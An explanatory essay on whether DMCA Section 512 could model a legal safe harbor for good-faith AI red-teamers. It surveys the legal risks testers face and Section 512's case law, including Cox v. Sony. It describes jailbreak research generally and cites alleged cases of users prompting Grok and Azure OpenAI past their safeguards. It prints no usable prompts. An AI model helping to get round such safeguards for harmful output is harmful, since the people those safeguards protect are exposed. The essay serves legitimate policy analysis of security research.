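# Section 512 of the DMCA as a model for legal protection of good-faith AI red-teaming

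## What AI red-teamers do and what they can be held liable for

AI red-teaming means trying to make an AI system fail or behave harmfully to find its flaws. Much of it takes place on commercial chatbots and image generators whose owners forbid it in their terms of service, so people who test in good faith can lose their accounts and might face a lawsuit. Some of them have asked for a safe harbor, which is a rule or promise that protects people from legal consequences if they meet stated conditions. A prominent example in United States law is Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), enacted in 1998. It limits the copyright liability of online service providers, such as a site that hosts its users' videos, on conditions that include acting on notices of infringement and having a policy for terminating repeat infringers. Whether a similar safe harbor would suit red-teamers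 depends on what they do and which legal claims they would need protection from.

### Red-teaming and jailbreaks

The term "red team" comes from computer security, where it means a group with permission to attack an organization's systems the way a real adversary would. AI researchers use it more loosely. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) applies it to the testing of released systems by outsiders, who may or may not have the owner's consent, and to a much wider range of flaws than break-ins. The 2023 US executive order on AI, by contrast, described "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", often under controlled conditions and together with the developer (quoted in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, 2025). The difference matters here because a tester who works with the developer has permission, and most of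 the legal trouble arises when testers act without permission or go beyond it.

In a mild example from KAIST, a South Korean university, organizers asked lay participants to look for stereotypes about *jibangdae*, the Korean word for universities outside the capital region, in a chatbot's answers. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reprints the instructions, which tell participants to think of stereotypes, guess where the model might answer with prejudice, continue the conversation over several turns, and judge how harmful the result is. A participant might ask the chatbot to choose between two job applicants with identical grades, then swap the names of their universities and see whether the choice changes. If it does, the developer has a flaw to fix, and the participant found it without breaking into anything.

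A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained or set it to refuse. To study jailbreaks, a researcher takes a request the model refuses, varies it, records which versions get through, and tries to work out why. Longpre and colleagues list weaknesses that outsiders found this way or by similar means, including safeguards that held up less well in languages with little training data. Such findings can have large consequences. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, temporarily withdrew its two newest models in June 2026 after the US government put export controls on them. According to Masnick (2026), the trigger was a jailbreak, and Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had told the government about it.

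Good-faith research is, roughly, testing done to find and fix flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. Each law and company policy defines it differently, and the wording affects which testing qualifies. The US Justice Department's definition covers security flaws. Longpre and colleagues extend it to any behavior that a company's usage policy disallows, which would include the Korean exercise.

### Staff, contractors and outsiders

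A developer's own staff attack the model with permission, often before release. They have the deepest access and the least legal worry. But their employer has an interest in the result, and Longpre and colleagues complain that outsiders can seldom reproduce the internal test results that companies publish.

Invited contractors have permission too, but only for what the invitation covers. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) provide for case-by-case exceptions that cover only the approved partner, use and conditions, so a contractor who goes beyond the agreed task is in much the same position as someone with no invitation. A less obvious risk is getting permission from the wrong party. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids jailbreaking "without prior authorization from Anthropic", and it applies to the end users of other companies' products that run on Claude. A bank that builds an assistant on Claude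 and hires people to attack it can give them permission to test its own systems, but it presumably cannot, on its own, exempt them from Anthropic's rules. Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher’s Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, advise testers to get written permission and check that it comes from the real owner, and they add that courts have not settled who exactly has to give it.

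Uninvited outsiders are academics, journalists, artists and hobbyists who test a public product on their own initiative. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" in the same list as terrorism and weapons development. The same policy allows research, model evaluation and benchmarking, so somebody who ran the Korean exercise on ChatGPT without asking would have trouble telling which rule applied. The argument for having uninvited testers is that a company's own team may be too small or too uniform to foresee how the product fails for its users, and that a company choosing its own examiners has a conflict of interest.

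An outsider can avoid part of the problem by testing a model whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are available for download. The outsider then has no account to lose, and research on one's own machine generally does not count as unauthorized access. But the most widely used products mostly run on computers controlled by the companies that own them, and flaws in those products affect users today.

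### What can happen to a tester

A tester may face civil or criminal liability. A private party can bring a civil suit, and the court can order the tester to pay or to stop. Criminal charges are brought by the government, and a conviction can mean prison. A tester can also be penalized without a court's involvement.

That penalty is account suspension. OpenAI reserves the right to suspend or terminate anyone it decides has broken its terms, and the user can appeal to OpenAI itself. Anthropic may warn users, slow their access or cut them off on suspicion alone. It also forbids banned users from returning through another account, so a researcher whose other projects depend on the same model can lose those projects along with the test.

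A company can also sue for breach of contract, because users agree to its terms by using the service. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid users to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", which fairly describes jailbreaking. OpenAI sends most disputes to arbitration but can still seek a court order against abuse of its services.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against unauthorized access to computers, allows both civil suits and prosecutions. A private plaintiff must plausibly claim at least $5,000 in harm. Park and Albert read *Van Buren*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, to mean that using a valid account for a forbidden purpose generally doesn't violate the CFAA. That reading favors red-teamers who enter prompts through their own accounts, but some courts have found that contract terms combined with a cease-and-desist letter can end a user's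 authorization.

Section 1201 of the DMCA forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software. Violations are mainly a civil matter, but become criminal when they are willful and for commercial advantage or private financial gain. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Copyright Office has taken the view that jailbreak prompts alone do not violate Section 1201. The center's allies in the Hacking Policy Council had asked for that clarification.

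Finally, generating the output may itself be a crime. Longpre and colleagues point out that knowingly asking a model for certain content can be illegal in some jurisdictions even when the purpose is testing, especially with image and video generators. A developer's permission removes most of the other risks for its staff, and for contractors who stay within their brief, but it doesn't remove this one.

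The lawsuits so far have targeted people who were plainly not doing research. In July 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued Terry Harwood for breach of its terms, alleging that he had used "misleading prompts" to get its Grok chatbot past its safeguards and make sexual images of children and adults. Maruf (2026), in *Elon Musk’s xAI sues user over allegedly creating child sexual abuse materials*, notes that police in South Carolina had already arrested Harwood over the alleged sexual exploitation of a minor. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes the suit as apparently the first by an AI company against a user over what its own system produced. Breach of contract does not ordinarily depend on motive, so a company could make the same claim against a researcher, though it would probably struggle to show much damage from a flaw report (a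 tester's notice to the developer describing a fault). While suing Harwood, xAI was also defending cases, including one in London, about whether the developer is responsible for what its users make.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) goes further, with claims under both the CFAA and section 1201 against people it accuses of bypassing the guardrails on its Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. The defendants allegedly got in with stolen customer credentials, so the case is a poor guide to what would happen to a tester using her own account. Still, Microsoft was suing three of the users over access alone, since it said they did not appear to have made anything that broke its terms.

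The closest thing to a claim against a good-faith tester came up in a copyright case. The New York Times probed OpenAI's model while preparing to sue the company. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI alleged this was hacking and sought dismissal on that ground.

I would be easy to conclude from so short a list that the risk is mostly theoretical.

Park and Albert think that companies often decide against suing researchers, partly because it looks bad, and that those with mature security programs seldom threaten to sue. But they also describe universities and other employers whose lawyers would rather stop a project than test unsettled law. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* similarly argues that AI companies' terms in effect threaten outside safety researchers with bans or legal action. Such threats can end a project even if no one files a lawsuit.

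### Four devices under one name

People who ask for a safe harbor may mean any of four legal devices, and whom the device binds matters more than what it is called. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, treats safe-harbor provisions and section 1201 exemptions as separate, while the Center for Cybersecurity Policy calls the exemptions safe harbors too.

| Device | Example | Who grants it | Whom it binds |
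|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory defense | Section 512 | Congress | Courts, and so anyone who brings a claim the statute covers |
| Exemption from a prohibition | The temporary section 1201 exemption for security research | The Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office | Anyone who would sue or prosecute over the exempted act under section 1201, but nobody relying on another law |
| Prosecutor's policy | The Justice Department's 2022 policy on CFAA charges | The department itself | Federal prosecutors, but not courts, states or private plaintiffs |
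| Private promise | A developer's commitment not to sue or ban testers who keep to stated rules | The developer | That developer only |

Suppose a graduate student jailbreaks a chatbot from her own paid account, then follows coordinated disclosure by reporting the flaw to the developer and waiting an agreed time before publishing. If the developer sues her for breach of contract, neither the Justice Department's policy nor a section 1201 exemption helps her. She needs a promise from that developer not to sue, or a statute that protects her from contract claims. If a federal prosecutor charges her under the CFAA, she can cite the department's policy, but the judge does not have to follow it. The developer's promise does not bind the prosecutor either, but it might help her if the developer had declared research like hers to be authorized, since the offense depends on a lack of authorization.

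### Section 512 is not section 1201

Sections 512 and 1201 are easily confused because they belong to the same act and both come up in arguments about AI testing. Section 1201 makes anyone who bypasses a lock on a copyrighted work liable, while section 512 shields service providers from liability when their users infringe copyright. Only section 1201 is among the eight areas of law that Park and Albert discuss as risks to security researchers.

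OpenAI's terms follow the section 512 pattern. Near the end, they give an address for copyright complaints, list what a complaint must contain, and provide for closing the accounts of repeat infringers. Under section 512, OpenAI is a company that others might sue, whereas under section 1201 an AI company would more likely be the one suing the tester.

A conditional shield like section 512 could protect testers without relying on the goodwill of the company whose product's flaws they exposed, because Congress would set the conditions in advance and a court would decide whether a tester had met them. Section 512 is an awkward model, however, because it covers only copyright, while testers face legal risks ranging from contract to criminal law. It also mainly protects companies from secondary liability, which is legal responsibility for a wrong that someone else committed, whereas red-teamers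 need protection for their own acts.

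## Section 512: protection for online intermediaries, on conditions

Section 512 came out of a trade between internet companies and copyright owners. By the mid-1990s, internet companies faced a real prospect of paying for their users' copyright infringement, and they persuaded Congress to limit that risk, as Ochoa recounts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026). Copyright owners feared that fast and easy digital copying would lead to infringement on a huge scale. The Congressional Research Service, in *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*, calls the outcome a "grand bargain": providers got protection from most forms of liability, and in exchange they had to cooperate with copyright owners against infringing customers.

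The danger to providers came largely from secondary liability. The Copyright Act expressly makes only the infringer liable, but courts had extended liability to others. Contributory liability applied to anyone who knew of infringing activity and induced it, caused it or materially contributed to it. Vicarious liability applied to anyone who profited directly from infringement and had the right and ability to supervise the infringer, even without knowing about the infringement. A copyright owner can choose statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), gives the range as $750 to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. At those rates, a site whose users had posted a thousand infringing songs could owe between $750,000 and $150 million.

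### Four protected functions

Section 512 of title 17 of the U.S. Code covers four things that an online service might do with other people's material.

| Function | Typical provider | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Conduit, 512(a) | A company that sells internet access | Someone else starts the transmission; the process is automatic; the provider does not choose or alter the material, or keep copies longer than the transmission needs |
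| Caching, 512(b) | A service that keeps temporary copies of web pages so that they load faster | The copies match the original; the provider respects the original site's passwords and fees; it removes a copy on notice, but only if the original has come down or a court has ordered its removal |
| Hosting, 512(c) | A site that stores its users' videos | No inaction after learning of infringement; no direct profit from infringement the host can control; prompt removal on notice; a registered agent |
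| Linking, 512(d) | A search engine | Much the same as for a host, applied to the link |

A company can perform several of these functions, and courts assess each separately, so a search engine that also hosts videos might lose protection for the videos and keep it for the links. Conduits have by far the lightest duties. They don't have to take anything down because, as Ochoa points out, the infringing transmission is already over by the time a copyright owner complains.

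A provider that qualifies owes no damages, costs or attorneys' fees. A court can still issue injunctions (orders to do or stop doing something), but only certain kinds. For example, it can order a host to close a named subscriber's account after weighing the burden on the host against the harm to the copyright owner.

Zimmerman, in *Your DMCA Safe Harbor Questions Answered* (2017), a practical guide for website operators, warns that section 512 does not protect providers against trademark, privacy or defamation claims, copyright claims under foreign law, or claims over their own infringement, even if accidental. He adds that many providers use a similar removal procedure for complaints that section 512 does not cover, and that complainants often accept it instead of suing.

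All four safe harbors also depend on section 512(i). A provider must adopt a policy of terminating repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances", tell its users about the policy, and reasonably implement it. Congress did not define "repeat infringer" or "appropriate circumstances", and providers have argued about both since. Providers must also accommodate "standard technical measures", which are tools that copyright owners and providers have agreed on, through an open, multi-industry process, for identifying or protecting works. Zimmerman wrote in 2017 that no such measures existed, which left the requirement without practical effect.

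Section 512(e), the one provision about researchers, protects the universities that employ them but leaves the researchers themselves liable. A nonprofit university acting as a service provider is not automatically treated as knowing about copyright infringement that a professor or employed graduate student commits while teaching or doing research. The university must give its users accurate information about copyright law, and it loses this protection if it has received more than two valid notices about the same person within three years.

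### What a host must do

Hosting has the most elaborate conditions, and people who propose section 512 as a model usually have these in mind.

Once a host has actual or red-flag knowledge of infringement, it must remove the material, or block access to it, "expeditiously" to keep its protection. The statute sets no specific deadline. Actual knowledge means knowing that specific material on the service infringes copyright. Red-flag knowledge means being aware of facts that make specific infringement obvious, even if nobody at the company has drawn that conclusion.

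A host also loses protection if it receives a financial benefit directly attributable to infringement that it has the right and ability to control. This condition closely matches the test for vicarious liability, which is odd because the defense is supposed to cover vicarious liability. Courts have dealt with the problem by reading "control" narrowly.

The host must also name an agent to receive complaints, both on its own site and in a directory kept by the Copyright Office. Zimmerman stresses that a host that does everything else but forgets to file the agent's details in the directory has no safe harbor. He says the same of a host whose listed email address no longer works, so he advises against listing the personal address of an employee who might leave.

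A valid notice of infringement is a written communication to that agent containing, in substance:

- the signature of the copyright owner or an authorized representative
- the work that the sender says someone has infringed
- the material to remove, with enough information for the host to find it
- contact details for the sender
- a statement that the sender believes in good faith that the use is unauthorized
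- a statement that the notice is accurate and, under penalty of perjury, that the sender has authority to act for the owner

The penalty of perjury applies only to the sender's claim to be authorized to act for the copyright owner. A sender who represents a record label does not commit perjury under this provision by being wrong about whether a video infringes. If a notice lacks the required elements, courts may not treat it as evidence of what the host knew. If a defective notice still identifies the work, the material and the sender, however, the host has to try to obtain a proper version.

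Under section 512(m), a host does not have to monitor its service or look for infringement to be protected. Copyright owners have to do the searching, and the host can wait to hear from them, so long as it acts on what it already knows.

### One notice, from filing to restoration

Suppose a pianist uploads her own recording of a Chopin nocturne to a video site. Chopin's music is out of copyright, but a record label owns a different recording of the nocturne, and the label's matching software wrongly matches her performance to that recording.

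On Monday, April 6, 2026, the label sends a notice to the site's agent. The site does not need to investigate who is right. It removes the video on Tuesday, April 7, and tells the pianist that day.

She replies on Friday, April 10, with a counter-notice. She identifies the video and where it appeared, and states under penalty of perjury that she believes in good faith that the site removed it by mistake or misidentification. She also has to sign the counter-notice, give her name, address and telephone number, consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court, and agree to accept legal papers from the label. On Monday, April 13, the site sends the label a copy and says it will restore the video in 10 business days.

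The site should restore the video 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, which here means between Friday, April 24, and Thursday, April 30. The label can prevent this only by first telling the site's agent that it has sued for a court order against the pianist. Even if the label does nothing, she loses at least 17 days. That delay hardly matters for a nocturne, but it could matter a great deal for a campaign video in the last two weeks before an election.

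The pianist takes on more risk than the label. She must swear that she believes the removal was a mistake, while the label swears only that it is authorized to act for the copyright owner. She also gives her home address to a company that has accused her of breaking the law. The label could have obtained her identity without a lawsuit anyway, because section 512(h) requires a court clerk to issue a subpoena to the site if the paperwork is in order.

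The site has less reason to restore the video than it had to remove it. Following the counter-notice procedure gives it immunity against a claim by the pianist, but its protection against the label doesn't depend on that procedure. Zimmerman describes counter-notices as optional for the host. If the terms of service let the site remove any video, as they commonly do, the pianist probably has no claim against it.

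Section 512(f) is the main remedy for a false notice. Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes must pay damages, including legal fees, to those injured by the removal. The same rule applies to a false counter-notice. The word "knowingly" makes this remedy hard to use. In *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015), about a home video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a copyright owner must consider fair use (copying that the law permits without the owner's consent) before sending a notice. But the court required only that the owner honestly believe the use was unlawful, even if that belief was unreasonable. The pianist would therefore struggle to recover anything from a label that had simply trusted its software.

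### How courts read the conditions

The leading case on knowledge is *Viacom v. YouTube*, which the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit decided in 2012. Viacom, the owner of MTV and Comedy Central, had sued over roughly 79,000 clips. It had strong evidence that YouTube knew about infringement in general. YouTube's employees had estimated that 75 to 80 percent of the site's streams contained copyrighted material.

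The court held that general awareness was not enough. Actual knowledge and red-flag knowledge both had to concern specific infringing items. Actual knowledge depends on what the provider believed, and red-flag knowledge depends on whether the facts it was aware of would have made the specific infringement obvious to a reasonable person. The court reasoned that a host can meet its duty to remove a clip promptly only if it knows which clip to remove. A host that had to act on a general suspicion would have to search for infringing clips, which section 512(m) excuses it from doing.

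The court also read "right and ability to control" narrowly. Every host must be able to delete what it stores in order to comply with notices. If that ability counted as control, complying with one condition would help to put the host in breach of another, so the court required "something more" than the ability to delete. Viacom could still win, because the court held that a host which deliberately avoids learning about specific infringement may count as knowing about it. It sent the case back to the lower court for a closer look at internal emails about particular clips. YouTube won there again in 2013, and the companies settled the following year.

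That reading was very favorable to hosts, but the court in *BMG v. Cox* (2018) read the repeat-infringer condition much less favorably for providers. BMG, a music company, sued Cox Communications, an internet access provider, over subscribers who shared songs through BitTorrent, a system for exchanging files directly between users. Cox claimed the conduit safe harbor and argued that "repeat infringers" meant people whom a court had found liable more than once, a definition that would have covered almost nobody.

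The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region that includes Virginia, rejected that argument and then looked at how Cox had applied its own policy. Employees had terminated accounts and reactivated them soon afterwards, sometimes on instructions in internal emails. When that practice ended, Cox largely stopped terminating accounts. The court accepted that a provider has some latitude in designing its policy, but found that Cox had not reasonably implemented the one it had. It also threw out BMG's $25 million verdict because of a faulty jury instruction. Under section 512(l), a provider that fails the safe harbor's conditions keeps every other defense it has, so it can still win the case.

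### Mistaken and abusive notices

Requesting removal takes little effort and refusing a request is risky for the provider, so some bad notices are likely. The best-known measurement is *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), by Urban, Karaganis and Schofield. They interviewed and surveyed providers and copyright owners, and examined notices from Lumen, a public archive of removal requests. They drew a random sample of 1,826 requests from more than 108 million submitted over six months, and checked each one in the sample by hand. Most of the 108 million were automated and addressed to Google's web search.

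In 4.2 percent of the requests, the targeted material did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which extrapolates to about 4.5 million requests in the full archive. A larger share, 28.4 percent, raised a clear question about validity, such as a failure to identify the material properly or a plausible case for fair use. A badly drafted request can still target a pirated film, so the 28.4 percent figure is not a rate of false notices, although it is often cited as one.

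The researchers also looked separately at requests to Google's image search, which came more often from individuals and small businesses. They judged about 70 percent of these questionable, but one prolific sender accounted for much of that, and without her requests the figure was about 37 percent. Both results come from Google's services, and I would hesitate to apply either rate to a small host that receives a few notices a month. The interviews are more informative about small hosts. Many providers said that they removed material even when they doubted the claim, because they feared liability, and that users seldom sent counter-notices.

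In 2020, after a study lasting more than four years, the Copyright Office concluded that the balance Congress had intended was now tilted against copyright owners. It thought courts had read red-flag knowledge so narrowly that it added little to actual knowledge, and had been too lenient about repeat-infringer policies. Copyright owners also complained that material reappeared as fast as they could have it removed. The Office recommended that Congress adjust several provisions but did not ask for a new system.

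These findings are compatible, because a procedure can remove too much lawful material and still fail to keep pirated films offline, particularly when software both sends and processes the notices. The disagreement is about which error matters more, and the counts in the two studies cannot settle that.

Later evidence suggests that the amount of abuse depends largely on who can use the procedure. In a 2021 transparency report, YouTube said that more than 8 percent of the videos targeted through its public complaint form were targeted abusively, a far higher rate than in the tools it reserved for approved copyright owners. YouTube was judging its own users, and hosts have an interest in stressing abuse, but that interest does not easily explain the gap between the tools. In 2023 Google sued two men, accusing them of using dozens of accounts to send fraudulent notices against more than 117,000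 web addresses, apparently to remove competitors from its search results. The suit relied on section 512(f), which works better against people who invent a copyright than against a record label that makes a mistake.

### *Cox v. Sony*

In 2018, while the BMG case was in the courts, Sony Music Entertainment and other music companies brought a bigger suit against Cox over infringement by its subscribers. The music companies had hired MarkMonitor, whose software detected illegal sharing of songs and traced it to particular internet connections. MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices in about two years.

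As the U.S. Supreme Court described it in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), Cox responded to infringement notices in stages. It sent a warning after the second notice about an account. After later notices, it cut off access until the subscriber responded, and then suspended service until the subscriber telephoned. After 13 notices, it could terminate the account. In the period at issue, Cox terminated 32 subscribers under this system and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also had messages in which Cox employees complained about the notices and were unwilling to give up subscribers' payments. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98 percent of the infringement identified in the notices.

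The earlier BMG decision had already ruled out the safe harbor for this period, so the remaining question was whether Cox was liable without it. The jury found Cox liable for contributory and vicarious infringement, found the infringement willful, and awarded $1 billion for 10,017 works, or slightly under $100,000 each. In 2024 the Fourth Circuit reversed on vicarious liability, reasoning that Cox did not profit directly from the infringement because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee whatever they did online. The court upheld contributory liability because Cox had kept supplying its service to people it knew would use it to infringe, and it ordered a new assessment of damages.

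On March 25, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed. All nine justices ruled for Cox, and seven joined Justice Thomas's opinion. They held that a provider is liable for contributing to a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service to infringe, and that a copyright owner can prove this intent in just two ways.

One is inducement, which means actively encouraging infringement through specific acts. The Court's example was *Grokster* (2005), in which file-sharing companies had promoted their software as a tool for infringing copyright. The other is providing a service tailored to infringement, meaning one with no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. The Court had found in 1984 that the Betamax video recorder had such a use, because people could record a television program and watch it later. Internet access clearly has lawful uses too. Sony had no evidence that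 Cox had promoted infringement, and the Court noted that Cox had discouraged it with warnings, suspensions and terminations. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to prevent it did not amount to intent.

This was a considerable change. Ochoa notes that lower courts had used the test of knowledge plus material contribution for over 50 years, and he criticizes the majority for treating a service like a product. The maker of a video recorder has no contact with the buyer after the sale, while an access provider has a continuing relationship with its customer and can end it after learning what the customer is doing. Cotropia and Gibson, in *Getting Online Copyright Right* (2026), also call the opinion "easy to criticize", partly for how it treats the ordinary meaning of "intent".

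Sony argued from section 512 itself that Congress must have thought access providers could be liable for continuing to serve repeat infringers. Otherwise, Sony reasoned, it would have been pointless to offer providers protection if they terminated those infringers. Justice Thomas answered that Sony "overreads the DMCA", which creates defenses and does not impose liability on anyone for serving known infringers. He cited section 512(l), under which failing to qualify for the safe harbor does not count against a provider's other defenses.

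That reading of section 512(l) is correct, but it doesn't really explain what purpose the conduit safe harbor now serves. Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, wrote in a separate opinion that the new rule "consigns the safe harbor provision to obsolescence", because access providers no longer face any realistic prospect of secondary liability, whatever they know about infringement and however they respond. Cox's lawyer had conceded at argument that the provision would do nothing in future. Under the majority's rule, she said, a provider could safely sell a connection to a customer who announces that another company has just cut him off after years of piracy. Providers can still be liable for inducing infringement or offering a service tailored to it, but she thought the safe harbor wouldn't help in those cases, since a company promoting infringement could hardly claim to be reasonably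 implementing a policy against it.

Her preferred test was the general law of aiding and abetting, under which a court can sometimes infer intent from sufficiently specific knowledge. Yet she agreed that Cox was not liable even under that test. MarkMonitor's notices identified a connection, which might serve a family, a hospital or a whole regional internet company, but not who had used it. It seems to follow that an access provider could ignore many ordinary notices under her approach too. A provider that knowingly served a customer who announced his piracy would be liable under her test and not under the majority's, but such customers must be rare. I think her objection about incentives is right in principle, but her rule would have restored less of the old pressure on providers than her opinion suggests.

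### What is left of the incentive

Conditional protection changes providers' behavior only if they would otherwise face liability. Roughly, a provider will meet the conditions when doing so costs less than the liability it expects to avoid. Before 2026, an access provider had to weigh the revenue from a repeat infringer's account against how much the account added to the risk of a verdict like the one against Cox. The 2026 decision removed much of that risk, but the account still brings in money every month. Section 512 itself did not change. Congress never ordered providers to terminate anyone, so their incentive to follow the policy on repeat infringers always depended on the threat of lawsuits.

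The existence of liability is not sufficient either. Cox terminated only 32 subscribers while lower courts recognized this form of liability, presumably because the company underestimated the risk or valued the revenue more. AI testers would likewise have little reason to accept burdensome conditions in exchange for protection from claims they did not expect to face.

*Cox* affects conduits and hosts very differently, a distinction that Justice Sotomayor's word "obsolescence" tends to obscure. A host keeps copies of its users' files on its own machines, so a copyright owner may be able to sue it for direct infringement, as the party doing the copying or displaying. Ochoa expects hosts to continue with notice and takedown for this reason. Direct and vicarious liability do not require knowledge or intent, so a host can't defeat them by showing that it meant no harm, but section 512(c) protects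 against both. Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* (2026) similarly suggests that attention may move to direct liability, which the decision did not address.

Services can also still be vicariously liable, because the Supreme Court had declined to hear Sony's appeal on that issue. Cox avoided vicarious liability because it charged a flat monthly fee, but a service that sells advertising may earn more when infringing material attracts more viewers. Ochoa thinks some lower courts will treat that extra revenue as a direct financial benefit.

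It is also unclear how far judges will follow the new rule. White & Case, in *The Cox effect* (2026), warns online marketplaces that plaintiffs may ask courts to infer intent from routine services. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* describes an early ruling that gives this warning some support, in a suit against the chipmaker NVIDIA over a toolkit for building AI language models. The toolkit allegedly included scripts to find and download a dataset containing the plaintiffs' books. NVIDIA argued that the toolkit was a general-purpose product like Cox's internet service, but the judge focused on the scripts and refused to dismiss the contributory claim. The ruling rests only on the plaintiffs' allegations, which they still have to prove. In a decision more favorable to access providers, the Supreme Court on April 6 set aside a judgment against Grande, another provider,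 and told the lower court to reconsider it in light of *Cox*.

Law firms have mostly advised clients to maintain their policies against infringement. Cooley, in *Supreme Court Confirms Limits on Contributory Liability for Copyright Infringement* (2026), recommends keeping reasonable policies, and Morgan Lewis, in *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), recommends policies that effectively discourage infringement. The opinion gives this advice reasonable support, since the Court treated Cox's warnings and suspensions as evidence that it had not encouraged infringement. A provider that abandoned such measures would not become liable for that alone, but it would lose helpful evidence against a claim of inducement.

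The scope of the decision is still in dispute. The Copyright Alliance, which speaks for copyright owners, reads it as covering only access providers that do not copy, host or induce infringement. The Congressional Research Service expects it to also make claims against AI companies and online marketplaces harder. *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (Bercu, 2026) rejects the idea that the Court told providers to ignore infringement. Bercu was responding to Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, who had called the Court's quick dismissal of decades of law "shocking", according to Bloomberg Government's *Copyright Head Chides Supreme Court's 'Shocking' Cox Opinion* (2026). At a Senate hearing in May, she said the decision had left "a bit of a hole in the law". *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?* (Donaldson, 2026) reports that the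 discussion turned to writing contributory liability into the statute, which would again give providers a liability from which section 512 could protect them.

Congress could also make some of the safe harbor's requirements mandatory, an option the Congressional Research Service raises. Providers would then be required, rather than encouraged, to meet them. Perlmutter's written testimony (2026) supports a different measure, which would let courts order access providers to block foreign websites devoted to piracy without deciding whether the providers had done anything wrong and without exposing them to damages. Such an order would bind a provider even if it faced no liability. Law360's *Bipartisan Legislation Floated To Fight Foreign-Website Piracy* reports that both chambers now have bills of this kind.

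## The request for a section 1201 exemption for AI research

Researchers already have some legal protection under the DMCA, through section 1201 rather than section 512. When Congress banned the bypassing of technical locks in 1998, it expected the ban to interfere with some lawful uses of copyrighted works, so it created a procedure for granting temporary exemptions every three years. Security researchers have such an exemption. In 2023 a petitioner requested one for AI research. The Librarian of Congress refused it in October 2024, for reasons that many supporters of the exemption welcomed.

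### How the rulemaking works

The Librarian acts on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, and respond to its views. Anyone can petition for an exemption, and the Office sorts the petitions into classes. It takes three rounds of written comments, the first mainly from supporters, the second from opponents and the third in reply, and then holds hearings. In the ninth proceeding, which ran from June 2023 to October 2024, the Office received 11 petitions for new or expanded exemptions and sorted them into seven classes, of which AI research was Class 4.

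According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), a petitioner must prove that the ban on bypassing locks is more likely than not to hinder people in making noninfringing uses of a particular class of copyrighted works within the next three years. The petitioner needs evidence that section 1201 is the cause. The Register also weighs five statutory factors, including the ban's effect on research and the effect of bypassing locks on the market for the works. A worthwhile activity does not qualify on its merits alone, and the Office stresses that a refusal is not a judgment on those merits.

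An exemption lasts three years. Renewal is fairly easy if someone petitions for it and nobody offers meaningful opposition, but any change to the wording counts as a new request and needs new evidence. The Librarian cannot grant exemptions from section 1201's separate ban on supplying tools for breaking locks, a limit NTIA has complained about. A researcher could therefore be allowed to break a lock but still risk liability by giving her software to a colleague.

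### The security-research exemption

The AI petition's supporters took their wording from the exemption for good-faith security research. The Librarian adopted that exemption in 2015 for a limited list of devices and dropped the list in 2018. It covers computer programs of any kind, on these conditions:

- the researcher works on a lawfully acquired device, or has authorization from the owner or operator of the computer or network
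- the only purpose is to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith
- the researcher works in an environment designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public
- the researcher uses the results primarily to promote security or safety, and does not keep or use them in a way that facilitates copyright infringement

Until 2021 the exemption also required the researcher to comply with every other applicable law. The Justice Department objected that a minor breach of an unrelated law could expose a researcher to much heavier liability under section 1201, and the Register agreed. The exemption now states instead that it is "not a safe harbor from, or defense to, liability" under other laws, and names the CFAA as an example.

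These conditions fit someone who buys a baby monitor and breaks the encryption on its software to find out whether strangers could watch through it. Unlike a host under section 512, she doesn't have to register with anybody or answer notices. She only has to be able to show, if challenged, that her work met the conditions. Testing a chatbot fits much less well, because the chatbot runs on the developer's computers. The tester can't buy those computers, so she needs the operator's authorization, and once she has it she has little need for an exemption.

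### What the petitioners asked for

Jonathan Weiss filed the original petition. He wanted researchers to be able to bypass access controls on generative AI models solely to study the models' biases. According to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024), he also wanted them to be able to share their techniques as well as their findings. He proposed no regulatory wording, filed nothing in the first round and did not appear at the hearing. Other supporters argued for the exemption instead, chiefly the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research, and a group of academics that included Shayne Longpre of MIT.

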